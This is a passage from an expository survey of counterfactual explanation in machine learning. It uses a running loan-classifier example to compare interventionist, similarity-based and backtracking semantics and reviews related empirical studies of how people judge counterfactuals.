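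Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, it makes no difference whether an explanation holds the other inputs fixed or leaves them alone. Many methods for producing counterfactual explanations assume that inputs don't affect each other, but this is rarely true when the inputs describe people.

An outcome can have a cause even if changing that cause would not have changed the outcome. Beckers imagines a firm where Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects everyone else. Nobody gets hired, so the firm would pass a fairness test that checks only whether an applicant would have fared better with a different attitude to religion. Under Beckers's definition of an actual cause, though, a religious applicant's religion is a cause of the rejection. Being religious is enough to bring about rejection through Billy, whatever Cindy does, and not being religious would not have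 been enough to bring it about through him.

### Whether a trained model has causes

For Karimi and colleagues and for Beckers, causal relations hold between things in the world that a model describes. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies causal notions to the model itself and asks which of its inputs caused its output. Following Woodward, Baron counts an input as a cause if some intervention on it, with the other inputs held fixed, would change the output. The intervention can set the input to any permitted value, however far from the actual one.

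By this test, income and savings both caused the loan refusal, although the nearest approved application may differ only in savings. Baron concludes that nearest counterfactuals always identify genuine causes but may leave others out. A dishonest lender could even choose a distance measure that puts every change of race further away than any change of income or savings, so that race never appears in an explanation. Baron therefore proposes giving people a complete list of causes to help them contest a decision, and a separate list of feasible changes to help them plan.

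A complete list has to cover groups of inputs, because race and income might reverse a decision only when both change. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, and Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible. The definition also needs to be narrowed, because it counts an input as part of a cause if changing it along with other inputs would change the output. Shoe size would then count whenever changing income is enough by itself. Beckers's definition of counterfactual dependence avoids this problem by allowing only sets in which every input is needed to change the output.

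Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, denies that a trained model has causes. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and explanations are meant to describe that function. The chip that runs the function goes through causes and effects, but it is a different object. If a faulty memory cell made a computer return "approve" for a score of 90, the computer would have malfunctioned, but the function's value would still be "refuse". The counterfactual "Had income been 50, the output would have been 'approve'" therefore states the function's value for a different input and does not describe a causal process.

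Buijsman keeps most of the interventional framework. A change of input meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention once "depends on" replaces "is caused by". But causes explain their effects and not the reverse, while mathematical dependence can run in both directions. Given a suitable distance measure, a search can go from a desired output to a single input, and one can often work out what data a model learned from without full access to the model. Buijsman settles the direction by pointing out that any computer running the model must have the input before it can compute the output.

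This solution takes the direction of explanation from the physical runs that Buijsman wanted to set aside, which concedes something to the causal side. It also does not cover explanations that rest on mathematical limits, such as the theorem that, outside special cases, no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. That explanation does not depend on the order of steps in a program, and Buijsman accepts that its direction must come from somewhere else.

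Both accounts give the same answers to ordinary counterfactual questions about inputs. On either account, the classifier would have approved (50, 25), and running it is a good way to check. The accounts differ when the hardware or code is faulty, because a causal explanation of a particular run has to include the fault.

### What data can settle

Computing the effect of an intervention requires equations, which data alone rarely supply. Pearl sorts questions into three levels. An observational question is how often people with an income of 45 get loans. An interventional question is how often people would get loans if someone set their income to 45. A counterfactual question is whether this refused applicant would have got a loan if their income had been 45. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, named these levels the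 Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one level does not determine the answer to every question at higher levels. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains, for any model that answers observational questions, there is another that gives the same observational answers but different answers about interventions.

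Suppose income and savings follow a joint normal distribution across applicants. Then S := 0.5X + U fits the data no better than a model in which savings determine income. Savings might determine income if, for example, people with savings can afford training. In that case, a raise to 45 leaves this applicant's savings at 25, and the classifier rejects the application. We can't tell which model is right from records of income and savings, however many we have, but we could from an experiment that gave raises to randomly chosen people.

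Experiments also leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to take a budgeting course or not, and half of each group gets a loan. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may get a loan for everyone who would otherwise have been refused and prevent everyone else from getting one. Someone who didn't take the course and was refused would have gotten a loan with it under the second hypothesis but not the first. Repeating the experiment would not settle which is true because, as Pearl points out about medical trials, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

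The theorem describes what data can settle without further assumptions. With a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, researchers can sometimes answer interventional questions from observational data. If age A is the only thing that affects both income and savings, they can compare people of the same age and then average over the ages in the population:

P(S = s | do(X = x)) = Σₐ P(S = s | X = x, A = a) P(A = a).

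Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which sets of variables can replace age in this formula. An effect that can be computed this way is called identifiable.

Counterfactuals about individuals usually require more, including the form of the equations. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are invertible, so that the observed features determine each person's background values exactly. They concede that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that methods without one also make causal assumptions, either that features do not affect one another or that people can block the effects without effort.

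A question about the classifier alone is much easier to answer. Past decisions would not determine how it treats an application unlike any it has received, but the lender can read its rule or submit the application. A deterministic classifier also has no hidden background values, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives fully deterministic models as a case where the answers about interventions determine the answers about counterfactuals. For language models, Beckers argues that the probabilities at all three levels take the same form, because nothing in his causal model affects the prompt. That claim depends on how one treats random sampling.

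### Learned models that do the calculation themselves

Neural networks can learn to do this kind of calculation, at least in small artificial cases. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained networks from scratch on sequences of pairs (x, y) that followed y = βx + u, where β stayed the same within a sequence and u varied from pair to pair. Each sequence then referred back to one pair and gave a new x, and the network had to predict what y would have been for that pair.

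The correct answer is y + β(new x − old x), the formula that gave savings of 27.5. A network can therefore succeed by estimating β from the examples and copying the right pair, without working out u separately. A transformer, the design behind current language models, made the smallest errors and needed the fewest examples. It had 12 layers and 8 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the sequence. Three older recurrent designs also learned the task, but a transformer without attention did no better than guessing the average, however many examples it received. Depth also helped. In tests on 100 sequences of 35 examples, the best way to arrange eight heads was to put one in each of eight layers. Training on more varied sequences also reduced the error.

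In a harder test, the networks received a simulated history of predator and prey populations. They had to produce the history that would have followed from different starting populations under the same random disturbances. The simplest recurrent network had the smallest error and the transformer the largest, though the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

Miller and colleagues tested small networks on artificial data with no hidden common causes. Their results show that these designs can learn to carry an individual's circumstances over into a counterfactual when training rewards it, but not that a chatbot does so when asked a what-if question in words.

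Some agents may have to learn causal models even if nobody trains them on causal questions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of interventions. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and two co-authors, 2025) proves a related result, that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a model that predicts how the environment responds to its actions. Both kinds of model predict the effects of interventions, but by the causal hierarchy theorem, that is generally not enough to determine what would have happened in a particular past case.

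## The backtracking view: keep the laws and change the starting conditions

In the loan model, the equations together with V = 40 and U = 5 imply savings of 25. Savings could have been 30 only if the savings equation had failed or V or U had been different. An interventionist counterfactual replaces the equation, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps it and changes V or U.

### The dilemma in a deterministic world

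Philosophers face the same choice about the whole world. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, considers a person who did not blink at a certain moment, and three plausible assumptions about what would have been true if they had:

- The distant past would have been the same.
- The laws of nature would still have held.
- Anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

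If the world is deterministic, the distant past and the laws together imply that the person did not blink. So if both would have stayed the same had the person blinked, we get the absurd result that if the person had blinked, they would not have blinked. Lewis avoids this by allowing a small miracle, which violates the actual laws. Dorr keeps the laws and lets the distant past differ.

This seems to threaten the ordinary practice of relying on history when judging counterfactuals. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* answers that history would have been different all the way back, but usually only very slightly until shortly before the event. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count the philosopher Barry Loewer among those who also prefer slightly changing background conditions to breaking laws.

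Dorr's argument supports changing the starting conditions, but not necessarily in ways that anyone would notice. He separates two readings of "if I had jumped out of this tenth-floor window". On the ordinary reading, the speaker would have died, while on the other, the speaker would have jumped only because someone had put up a safety net. Dorr's argument concerns the ordinary reading, but explaining higher savings by a higher income is more like assuming the safety net.

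Some philosophers reject both options. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that on one natural reading, a different choice would neither have violated a law nor changed the initial conditions of the universe. *Special-science counterfactuals* suggests that the world may be indeterministic at the level that sciences such as economics describe, even if physics is deterministic. This does not help with the loan model, because its equations are deterministic once V and U are fixed.

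### People switch between the two readings

*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado) describes a firing squad. Anne gives a signal, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. The riflemen always follow the signal and never miss, and one shot is enough to kill. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? If an intervention stops only Bob, Chuck still shoots and Dan dies. But if Bob still follows the signal, his not shooting means Anne gave none, so Chuck did not shoot either and Dan survived.

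Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. When Sloman and Lagnado described this structure abstractly in 2005, about 80 percent of participants gave the interventional answers, saying that the first and last events would both still have occurred. But almost everyone gave the backtracking answers when Rips and Edwards used mechanical devices with the same structure. Rips also found in 2010 that people's answers about earlier causes depended on how common those causes were, which would not matter if people always imagined an intervention.

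Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards experiment with 40 people. In one device, component A started B and C, and D operated only if both B and C did. When asked what would have happened if B had not operated, 24 people backtracked and 8 answered as if someone had intervened on B.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions explained the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the final effect first, while most of Rips and Edwards's participants worked forwards from the first cause. In a second experiment, with 320 people, Gerstenberg's team varied the order. People were more likely to backtrack if they were first asked about the causes of the imagined change, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compares several computational models with existing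 results and finds that the best-fitting model backtracks and produces order effects.

Wording also affects how much people backtrack. Rips and Edwards found less backtracking when they said a component had "failed", which suggests a local fault, than when they said it had "not operated". These results mean that someone who asks a lender what would have happened "if savings had been higher" may have either reading in mind. They do not show that either reading is a mistake.

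### Calculating a backtracking counterfactual

Many background values would give savings of 30. V could stay at 40 while U rises to 10, or U could stay at 5 while V rises to 50. To weigh such alternatives, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a backtracking conditional to the causal model. It is written P_B(u′ | u) and gives the probability of each alternative list of background values u′, given the actual list u. Multiplying it by P(u), the ordinary probability of u, gives a joint distribution over actual and alternative backgrounds. The calculation then has three steps:

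1. Cross-world abduction keeps only the pairs in which u produces the observed facts and u′ makes the antecedent true, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Marginalisation adds up the probabilities over u, which leaves a distribution over u′ alone.
3. Prediction puts u′ into the unchanged equations and works out the consequent.

In the loan example, the observed facts fix V at 40 and U at 5. Suppose the alternative values V′ and U′ follow independent normal distributions centred on 40 and 5, with equal standard deviations. The most probable alternative then minimises (V′ − 40)² + (U′ − 5)².

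"Had savings been 30" requires 0.5V′ + U′ = 30. The smallest change that satisfies this equation is V′ = 42 and U′ = 9, so income is 42 and the score is 42 + 60 = 102. The intervention do(S = 30) leaves income at 40 and gives a score of 100. The backtracking score is higher because higher savings are partly a sign of higher income.

"Had the classifier approved" requires a score of at least 100. The score is X + 2S, which equals 2V′ + 2U′, so V′ and U′ must add up to at least 50, up from the actual 45. The smallest change adds 2.5 to each, which makes income 42.5 and savings 21.25 + 7.5 = 28.75.

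These are only the most probable values. If both standard deviations are 5, the full calculation for savings of 30 gives income a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The classifier approves when income is at least 40, which has a probability of about 0.67. If both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.99. Under do(S = 30), approval is certain.

### Diagnosing and contesting a decision

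Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this calculation to define an explanation. The fact that the input was x rather than x′ explains why the output was y rather than y′ if x′ is the most probable input had the output been y′. In the loan example, the explanation for the refusal is that income was 40 rather than 42.5 and savings were 25 rather than 28.75.

Backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is how a different output would have come about. The alternative case also stays close to the data, because it comes from the same equations as the actual case. An intervention, by contrast, can produce combinations that the equations make very unlikely, such as high savings with a low income and nothing to explain the difference.

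A person contesting a decision may also want to know what kind of applicant the lender would have approved. If the complaint is about race or gender, it may be unclear what intervening on that attribute would mean, and von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest backtracking as an alternative. Backtracking is less suitable when the complaint is that a clerk mistyped the income, because the calculation would also change savings unless the model had a separate background variable for typing errors.

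An applicant also cannot use this answer as advice. If they put a gift of 5 into savings, they will score 100, not 102, because the gift does not raise income.

### Deep backtracking counterfactuals

The loan calculation is easy because its equations are simple and known. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) extends it to images with a method called DeepBC. The method starts from a known causal graph and trains a separate neural network for each equation. Each network can be run in reverse, at least approximately, to recover background values from an observed case. The method then searches the background values that make the antecedent true for those closest to the recovered ones, and runs the networks forwards on them to produce the counterfactual image. Another version draws random samples instead of returning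 a single image.

If the only variables are an input and a classifier's output, the search becomes a version of the nearest counterfactual explanation that measures distance between background values instead of between inputs.

Kladny and colleagues first tested DeepBC on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause brighter ones. When they asked what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, DeepBC made it both brighter and thicker, like other digits in the data. An intervention made it brighter without changing its thickness, which produced unusual images. When they changed the thickness instead, the two methods agreed, because thickness's only cause in the model is its own background variable.

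They also used photographs of celebrities, with a causal model of age, gender, beards and baldness. To give an elderly woman a beard, a version of DeepBC that changes few background variables changed her gender but not her age, and the change in gender increased baldness. A method without the causal model also changed her gender but left baldness as it was.

Kladny and colleagues then compared the methods on 500 random changes to the celebrities' attributes. The scores below are averages, and lower is better.

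| Method | Squared change in attributes | Squared change in background values | Implausibility of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |
| DeepBC with a wrong causal graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
| Search without a causal model | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |

DeepBC's results were more plausible than those of interventions, which supports the claim that backtracking stays closer to the data. But the search without a causal model, which used a general encoding of the images, produced even more plausible results. DeepBC also changed the background values least, but it is designed to minimise something close to that change. It scored almost as well on this measure with the wrong causal graph, so a good score is weak evidence that the causal model is right.

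### How much the weights decide

Background values must be close to the actual ones, so this view needs a definition of closeness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that any distance d can define a backtracking conditional P_B(u′ | u) proportional to exp(−d(u′, u)). This expresses Lewis's similarity between worlds as a probability. At the other extreme, P_B can depend only on how common each background is, regardless of the actual values.

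The choice can change the answer considerably. Each row below gives the most probable approved application under different assumptions about V and U.

| Which background values can vary | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| V and U equally | 42.5 | 28.75 |
| Both, but V has three times the standard deviation | 44.5 | 27.75 |
| Only V | 45 | 27.5 |
| Only U | 40 | 30 |

The third row matches the effect of a raise to 45, and the fourth is the nearest approved application when distance is the sum of absolute changes. So the same semantics can support several of the answers reached under the other two views.

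de Aguas and Jullum propose choosing in advance which background variables can change, as in the last two rows. This fixes another problem. With normal weights, "had income been 45" sets V to 45 but still lets U vary around 5, although the antecedent does not require it. The classifier approves only if U is at least 5, so the probability of approval is one half, however small the standard deviation. Holding U at 5 makes approval certain, as on the interventional view.

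De Aguas and Jullum also tested their approach on census data, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 200 people with a negative prediction, they calculated how often an alternative background would reverse it. When all the background variables could vary independently of their actual values, the average probability was 0.089. Allowing only the background variable for education to vary reduced this to 0.076. Keeping the alternative backgrounds close to the actual ones reduced these averages to 0.051 and 0.032, respectively. Requiring closeness therefore lowered the probability more than restricting which variables could vary, but they warn that observational data cannot determine how close the backgrounds should be.

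Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, regard this dependence as the semantics' main drawback. Their method, BRACE, drops the probabilities and minimises a weighted sum of the change in inputs and the change in background values. They tested it on the case of a 24-year-old woman whom a credit model rated high-risk for a loan of $4,308 over 48 months. DeepBC changed her age to 27, the loan to $2,727 and the term to about 36 months. BRACE left her age alone and, with one setting of the weight, changed the loan to $3,736 and the term to 33 months. The user must still choose the weight, and another setting gave a loan of $4,087. Fatemi and colleagues prefer BRACE's answers because they are easier to act on, but DeepBC's answer could be the better diagnosis.

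### Different causal structures, same answers

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models give the same backtracking answers if they have the same background variables and the same backtracking conditional, and every list of background values produces the same outcome in both. Their example has three models with one background variable U:

- X := U and Y := X, so X causes Y.
- Y := U and X := Y, so Y causes X.
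- X := U and Y := U, so neither causes the other.

X and Y both equal U in all three models, so "Had X been 1, Y would have been 1" is true in each of them on the backtracking view. On the interventional view, it is true in general only in the first model.

In the loan example, suppose V is the quality of the applicant's job, which determines income and also affects savings directly, so that S := 0.5V + U. Every backtracking answer stays the same, including that savings would most probably have been 27.5 if income had been 45. But a raise without a better job would now leave savings at 25, and the classifier would refuse the loan. The applicant therefore cannot use backtracking alone to decide whether to ask for the raise.

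Backtracking answers also have the advantage of requiring less causal knowledge. A modeller needs to know what each list of background values produces, but not which variable affects which along the way. That is still a lot to know, because data alone do not generally show which background variables are right. When Kladny and colleagues reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness and retrained their networks, the answers changed. This does not contradict the proof, because the retrained model had different background variables.

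### When no starting conditions will do

Some antecedents have no backtracking solution. If Y := X, no background values can make Y differ from X. No values of V and U can make the classifier approve an income of 40 with savings of 25, so the backtracking view gives no answer about what would have followed if the classifier had approved this application. Fatemi and colleagues prove that one backtracking solution always matches the interventional answer if the observed variables and the background values determine each other. Their proof does not cover this case because the classifier's output has no background variable of its own.

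The philosopher Tyrus Fisher's solution is to backtrack when possible and to intervene only when necessary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose combining the two in one model, by giving each equation an extra background variable called a regime variable. For the loan decision, it works as follows:

Y := the classifier's usual output if R = "obs", otherwise R.

When R is "obs" (observational), the equation works normally. When R is "approve", the output is an approval whatever the score, as if a staff member had overruled the classifier. Keeping every regime variable at "obs" gives pure backtracking. Setting one to a chosen value and holding everything else in the background fixed gives an ordinary intervention. If the regime variables are given probabilities, a single calculation can cover both kinds of change. In related work, *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that allowing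 backtracking can change which events count as causes.

The combined model always has a solution if overrides are possible, but it needs more weights. Suppose an override has a probability of 1 percent, whatever the applicant's circumstances. If V and U vary with standard deviations of 5, about 24 percent of alternative applicants reach a score of 100 on their own. The counterfactual "Had the decision been an approval, someone would have overruled the classifier" then has a probability of about 4 percent. With standard deviations of 1, very few applicants reach 100, and the counterfactual has a probability of about 98 percent. Records of past decisions might show how often staff overrule the classifier, but not how far this applicant's circumstances should be allowed to vary.

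## Whether the views disagree as logics, and how people judge

People who disagree about the loan can often trace the disagreement to a fact that one of them holds fixed and the other lets vary. The similarity and interventional views might also differ as logics, so that an inference could be valid on one view but not the other, however anyone ranks the worlds or writes the equations. David Galles and Judea Pearl argued in 1998 that the logics do not differ for causal models without feedback, because such models add no restrictions beyond those in Lewis's framework. Halpern found in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2018) that their argument fails, although a narrower version of their conclusion is true.

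### Where the logics match

In a recursive, or acyclic, causal model, the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier variables and on the background. Halpern proves that every recursive model has a matching set of ranked worlds in which exactly the same counterfactuals are true, as long as the antecedents set one or more variables to particular values. In the proof, each combination of values is a world, and the closest world is the one the equations produce after the intervention.

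In the loan model, the closest world with an income of 45 is then one where savings are 27.5 and the classifier approves. The world with an income of 45 and savings of 25 ranks further away, even though its savings and the classifier's refusal match the actual world. Lewis's logic allows this ranking, although it does not follow everyday resemblance.

In the other direction, only some rankings have a matching causal model. Halpern gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, which could stand for whether Ann, Bob and Carl go to a party. All three actually stay at home, and a ranking can make these statements true together:

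- If Ann had gone, neither Bob nor Carl would have gone.
- If Ann and Bob had gone, Carl would have gone.
- If Ann and Carl had gone, Bob would have gone.

In the ranking, the closest world is the one where only Ann goes, and the next closest is the one where all three go. No recursive model allows this combination. In such a model, either Carl's choice has no effect on Bob's or Bob's has no effect on Carl's. If Carl's has no effect on Bob's, then Bob stays at home whenever Ann goes, which contradicts the third statement. If Bob's has no effect on Carl's, the second statement fails in the same way. A principle that Galles and Pearl had named reversibility excludes such combinations. Causal models therefore do add a restriction to Lewis's logic.

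A classifier that computes its output in a fixed sequence has no feedback, and neither does a language model that generates one token after another. A similarity theorist and an interventionist can therefore agree on every answer to questions that set such a model's inputs to exact values. Any disagreement would be about which ranking or equations to use.

### A cycle that no ranking fits

The match fails when variables affect one another in a circle. *Filtering semantics for counterfactuals* (Santorio 2014) describes a love triangle in which Billy pursues Andy, Charlie pursues Billy, and Andy pursues Charlie. Suppose that each goes to a party exactly when the person they pursue is there and their pursuer is not, and that all three in fact stay home. If Andy had gone, Billy would have gone and Charlie would have stayed away. If Billy had gone, Charlie would have gone and Andy would have stayed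 away. If Charlie had gone, Andy would have gone and Billy would have stayed away.

These rules have exactly one solution after any intervention, so the interventional view makes all three counterfactuals true. No ranking of worlds can make all three true. If Andy is there in a closest world where at least one of Andy, Billy and Charlie goes, then that world is also one of the closest where Andy goes, so Billy is there and Charlie is not. But it is then also one of the closest worlds where Billy goes, so Charlie must be there, which is a contradiction. Starting from Billy or Charlie leads to the same kind of contradiction.

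Halpern uses equations of this form to show that Galles and Pearl were wrong to ignore one of Lewis's axioms. They ignored it because it involves antecedents with "or", which interventions cannot express. None of the three counterfactuals about the party contains "or", but the proof that they conflict depends on a world where Andy or Billy or Charlie goes.

Halpern doubts that models like this describe causation well and knows of no interesting real situation that needs one. Even the circular relation between a gas's pressure and volume may disappear once a model includes time. Santorio instead argues that ordinary speakers reject an inference that every fixed ranking makes valid, and proposes letting the ranking change with the antecedent by filtering the facts and laws that determine it. For example, supposing that Andy goes suspends the rule for Andy's attendance, while supposing that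 Billy goes suspends a different rule. Santorio concludes that adding interventions to possible-worlds semantics produces a new theory with its own logic, rather than just Lewis's theory with a causal measure of closeness.

### Antecedents with "or"

"Had income been 45 or savings been 30" does not say which equation an intervention should replace. The philosopher R. A. Briggs extended causal models to such sentences with a rule that *Causality Without Causal Models* states as follows, where [A]C means that C would hold after an intervention that makes A true:

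[A or B]C holds exactly when [A]C, [B]C and [A and B]C all hold.

The sentence about the loan passes this test. Either change alone is enough for approval, and both together give a score of 105.

One objection to the rule is that it validates simplification of disjunctive antecedents, the inference from "if A or B, then C" to both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* gives a counterexample to this inference, though it often sounds right. Someone might say that if it were raining or snowing in Washington, it would be likely, but not certain, that it was raining. Simplification would imply that if it were snowing there, it would probably be raining.

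Simplification also conflicts with the assumption that logically equivalent antecedents can be freely substituted for each other. "Someone strikes the match" is equivalent to "someone strikes the match, or someone strikes it after soaking it". If the match would light when struck, substitution and simplification together imply that it would also light when struck after soaking. Briggs therefore has to give up free substitution.

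Modus ponens, the step from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C", also fails in Briggs's logic when C is itself a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Briggs's example of a captain who decides whether to order an execution, and the same problem arises in the loan model. An intervention that sets savings to 25 cuts their link to income, so it is true that "if savings had been 25, then if income had been 45, the classifier would have refused". Savings are in fact 25. But "if income had been 45, the classifier would have refused" is false, because without the intervention savings would have risen with income.

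### The two-switches experiment

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2017), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how people judge counterfactuals. Participants saw a diagram of a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on whenever both switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. Each participant judged one of five counterfactuals and a check sentence that was clearly false. The researchers collected answers from 2,299 native speakers of American English and kept 1,425, excluding mostly people who got the check sentence wrong.

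| Counterfactual | Answers | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If B was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

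Most people accepted the first two sentences and few accepted the fourth, but no ranking of worlds makes the first two true and the fourth untrue. In any closest world where the switches are not both up, at least one is down. If A is down, that world is also one of the closest worlds where A is down, so the light is off. The same holds if B is down. This argument works however similarity is measured.

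Briggs's rule also fits these results poorly. It makes the third sentence false, because the light would be on if both switches were down, but 69 percent of participants called it true.

Two simpler explanations don't fit the results. Participants did not usually take "or" to exclude "both", because 81 percent accepted "switch A or switch B is down" when both were down. The words "not both up" were not too confusing either, because in a different circuit, where the light was on only if both switches were up, 85 percent agreed that it would be off if the switches were not both up. But each person in the main experiment judged only one of the five sentences, so the results compare groups and do not show any individual accepting the first two and rejecting the fourth.

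Ciardelli and colleagues propose dividing the facts into a background, which stays fixed, and a foreground, which can vary freely. The foreground contains the facts that help make the antecedent false and whatever depends causally on them. When people suppose that A is down, B's position stays in the background. When they suppose that the switches are not both up, both positions can vary, and the light is off in only two of the three arrangements that fit the supposition. The sentence with "or" comes out true because it raises two separate suppositions, A down and B down. Two clauses that are true in the same situations can therefore have different effects inside a counterfactual.

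### Whether every way of making the antecedent true counts

The background theory can be too demanding. Lassiter imagines a Rolling Stones concert with 90,000 fans. If not all of them had come, there would surely still have been a lot of people there. But each fan's presence helps make the antecedent false, so the theory lets every fan's attendance vary. One of the resulting arrangements has nobody coming, which makes the sentence untrue under the theory. Similarly, if ten riflemen had not all fired at a prisoner, the prisoner would presumably still have died, but the antecedent also allows an arrangement in which none of them fired.

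Lassiter's solution keeps interventions but weights each one by how likely it is to have come about, given the causal model. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that a colonel orders two riflemen to fire, and each rifle independently fails 10 percent of the time. The two cases where exactly one man fires each get a weight of about 0.09, and the case where neither fires gets about 0.02. The probability that the prisoner would still have died if the two had not both fired is therefore about 0.18 ÷ 0.20, or 0.9.

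Nothing in the hallway story makes one arrangement of the switches more likely than another, so the light has a two-thirds chance of being off. Lassiter suggests that this middling value explains why so many participants answered "indeterminate". But the weights explain the answers about the switches less well than those about the concert, because participants accepted the "on" sentence almost exactly as often as the "off" sentence, even though the same calculation gives the light only a one-third chance of being on.

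The method also covers denials that leave many alternatives open. Einstein said that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. No single intervention corresponds to not being a physicist, but a distribution over other careers could make his claim true. Pearl's example of the diners and their taxi driver required something similar.

### Whether the problem is the word "not"

Schulz's *The similarity approach strikes back* defends the similarity view in two steps. It first proves that the background theory can itself be stated as a ranking of worlds, with a looser limit on which worlds count as close enough. It then reports an experiment whose result neither theory predicts correctly. The wiring was the same as before, but A was down, B was up and the electricity was off. Fifty-one people judged whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches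 were not both up.

The switches are already not both up, so only the electricity changes on both the similarity view and the background theory. The switches stay in different positions, so the light stays off and the sentence is true. But 27 people judged it false and 14 judged it true. Schulz concludes that "not both up" introduces each of the three possible arrangements as a separate supposition, much as "or" does. People can then apply ordinary similarity to each one. This account keeps minimal change but gives up the idea that equivalent antecedents are interchangeable.

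Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, found more evidence that negation matters. In their scenario, twins called Arthur and Bill are trying to balance a see-saw while both sitting on the left. With 200 participants in each of three experiments, they confirmed that people accept "or" sentences more readily than sentences with "not both". Negation also made a difference when the sentence mentioned only one twin. More people agreed that the see-saw would balance if Arthur was on the right than agreed that it would balance if he was not on the left, although left and right were the only places he could sit.

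Participants also chose pictures of what they had imagined. Only 11 percent included a picture of both twins on the right after reading that Arthur was on the right. About half did after reading that he was not on the left, and about three quarters did after reading that the twins were not both on the left. In a fourth experiment, with 300 people, negation had a smaller effect on plain statements than on counterfactuals, so the general difficulty of negative sentences cannot explain the whole difference.

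Romoli and colleagues therefore keep minimal change and let the question under discussion determine which alternatives a negation raises. Ciardelli and colleagues had also replaced "down" with "not up" in a follow-up test and found little change, with 75 percent accepting the sentence about switch A. But only 36 people judged that sentence, and the researchers had rejected 72 percent of the responses in that part of the test, so the see-saw experiments are better evidence on this point.

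### A test without "or" or "not"

Neither word can explain the results of a later experiment. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested reciprocity, the rule that "if B, then C" follows from "if A, then B", "if B, then A" and "if A, then C". Lewis's account makes this rule valid for any ranking, and Stalnaker built it into the fourth condition on his selection function.

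One of their three scenarios has two switches, each of which can be up, in the middle or down. A shaded area covers the up and middle positions. The light is on only when A is in the middle and B is in the shaded area. At present A is in the middle and B is down, so the light is off. Participants judged these sentences, among others:

- If B were in the shaded area, both switches would be.
- If both were in the shaded area, B would be.
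- If B were in the shaded area, the light would be on.
- If both were in the shaded area, the light would be on.

Reciprocity implies that anyone who accepts the first three sentences should accept the fourth. But someone who supposes that both switches are in the shaded area may imagine A moving up, which would leave the light off. Of the 78 people analyzed, 39 accepted the first three and rejected the fourth in at least one scenario where they also answered the control questions correctly. Across all scenarios, people who accepted the first three rejected the fourth 28 percent of the time.

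Unlike the two-switches study, this experiment tested whether the same person would accept the premises and reject the conclusion. It also avoids a weakness of earlier counterexamples. Andrew Bacon described two balls on opposite slopes, each of which would knock the other down if it fell. A defender of similarity can reply that "ball A falls" refers to an earlier moment in the antecedent than in the consequent, so the example does not fit the rule. The switch scenario does not depend on such a sequence.

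McHugh and Klochowicz propose abandoning the similarity view, but the background theory fails here too. It holds A's middle position fixed, because that position is compatible with both switches being in the shaded area, and so it makes the fourth sentence true. They favour McHugh's theory, in which the part of the world that the antecedent is about can vary. "Both switches are in the shaded area" could be about both switches or only about the switch that makes it false, which would explain why people disagree. About 70 percent of answers to the fourth sentence were "true", so the experiment shows that people do not reliably follow reciprocity, but not that they usually reject it. Causal models obey reciprocity when every antecedent sets variables to exact values, but "in the shaded area" leaves two positions open.

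### Two attempts to join the camps

Two proposals from 2025 bring the frameworks closer together. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes similarity instead of leaving it to judgement. Each state consists of a list of causal rules and a list of facts. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A "small miracle" is then a minimal change to the list of rules.

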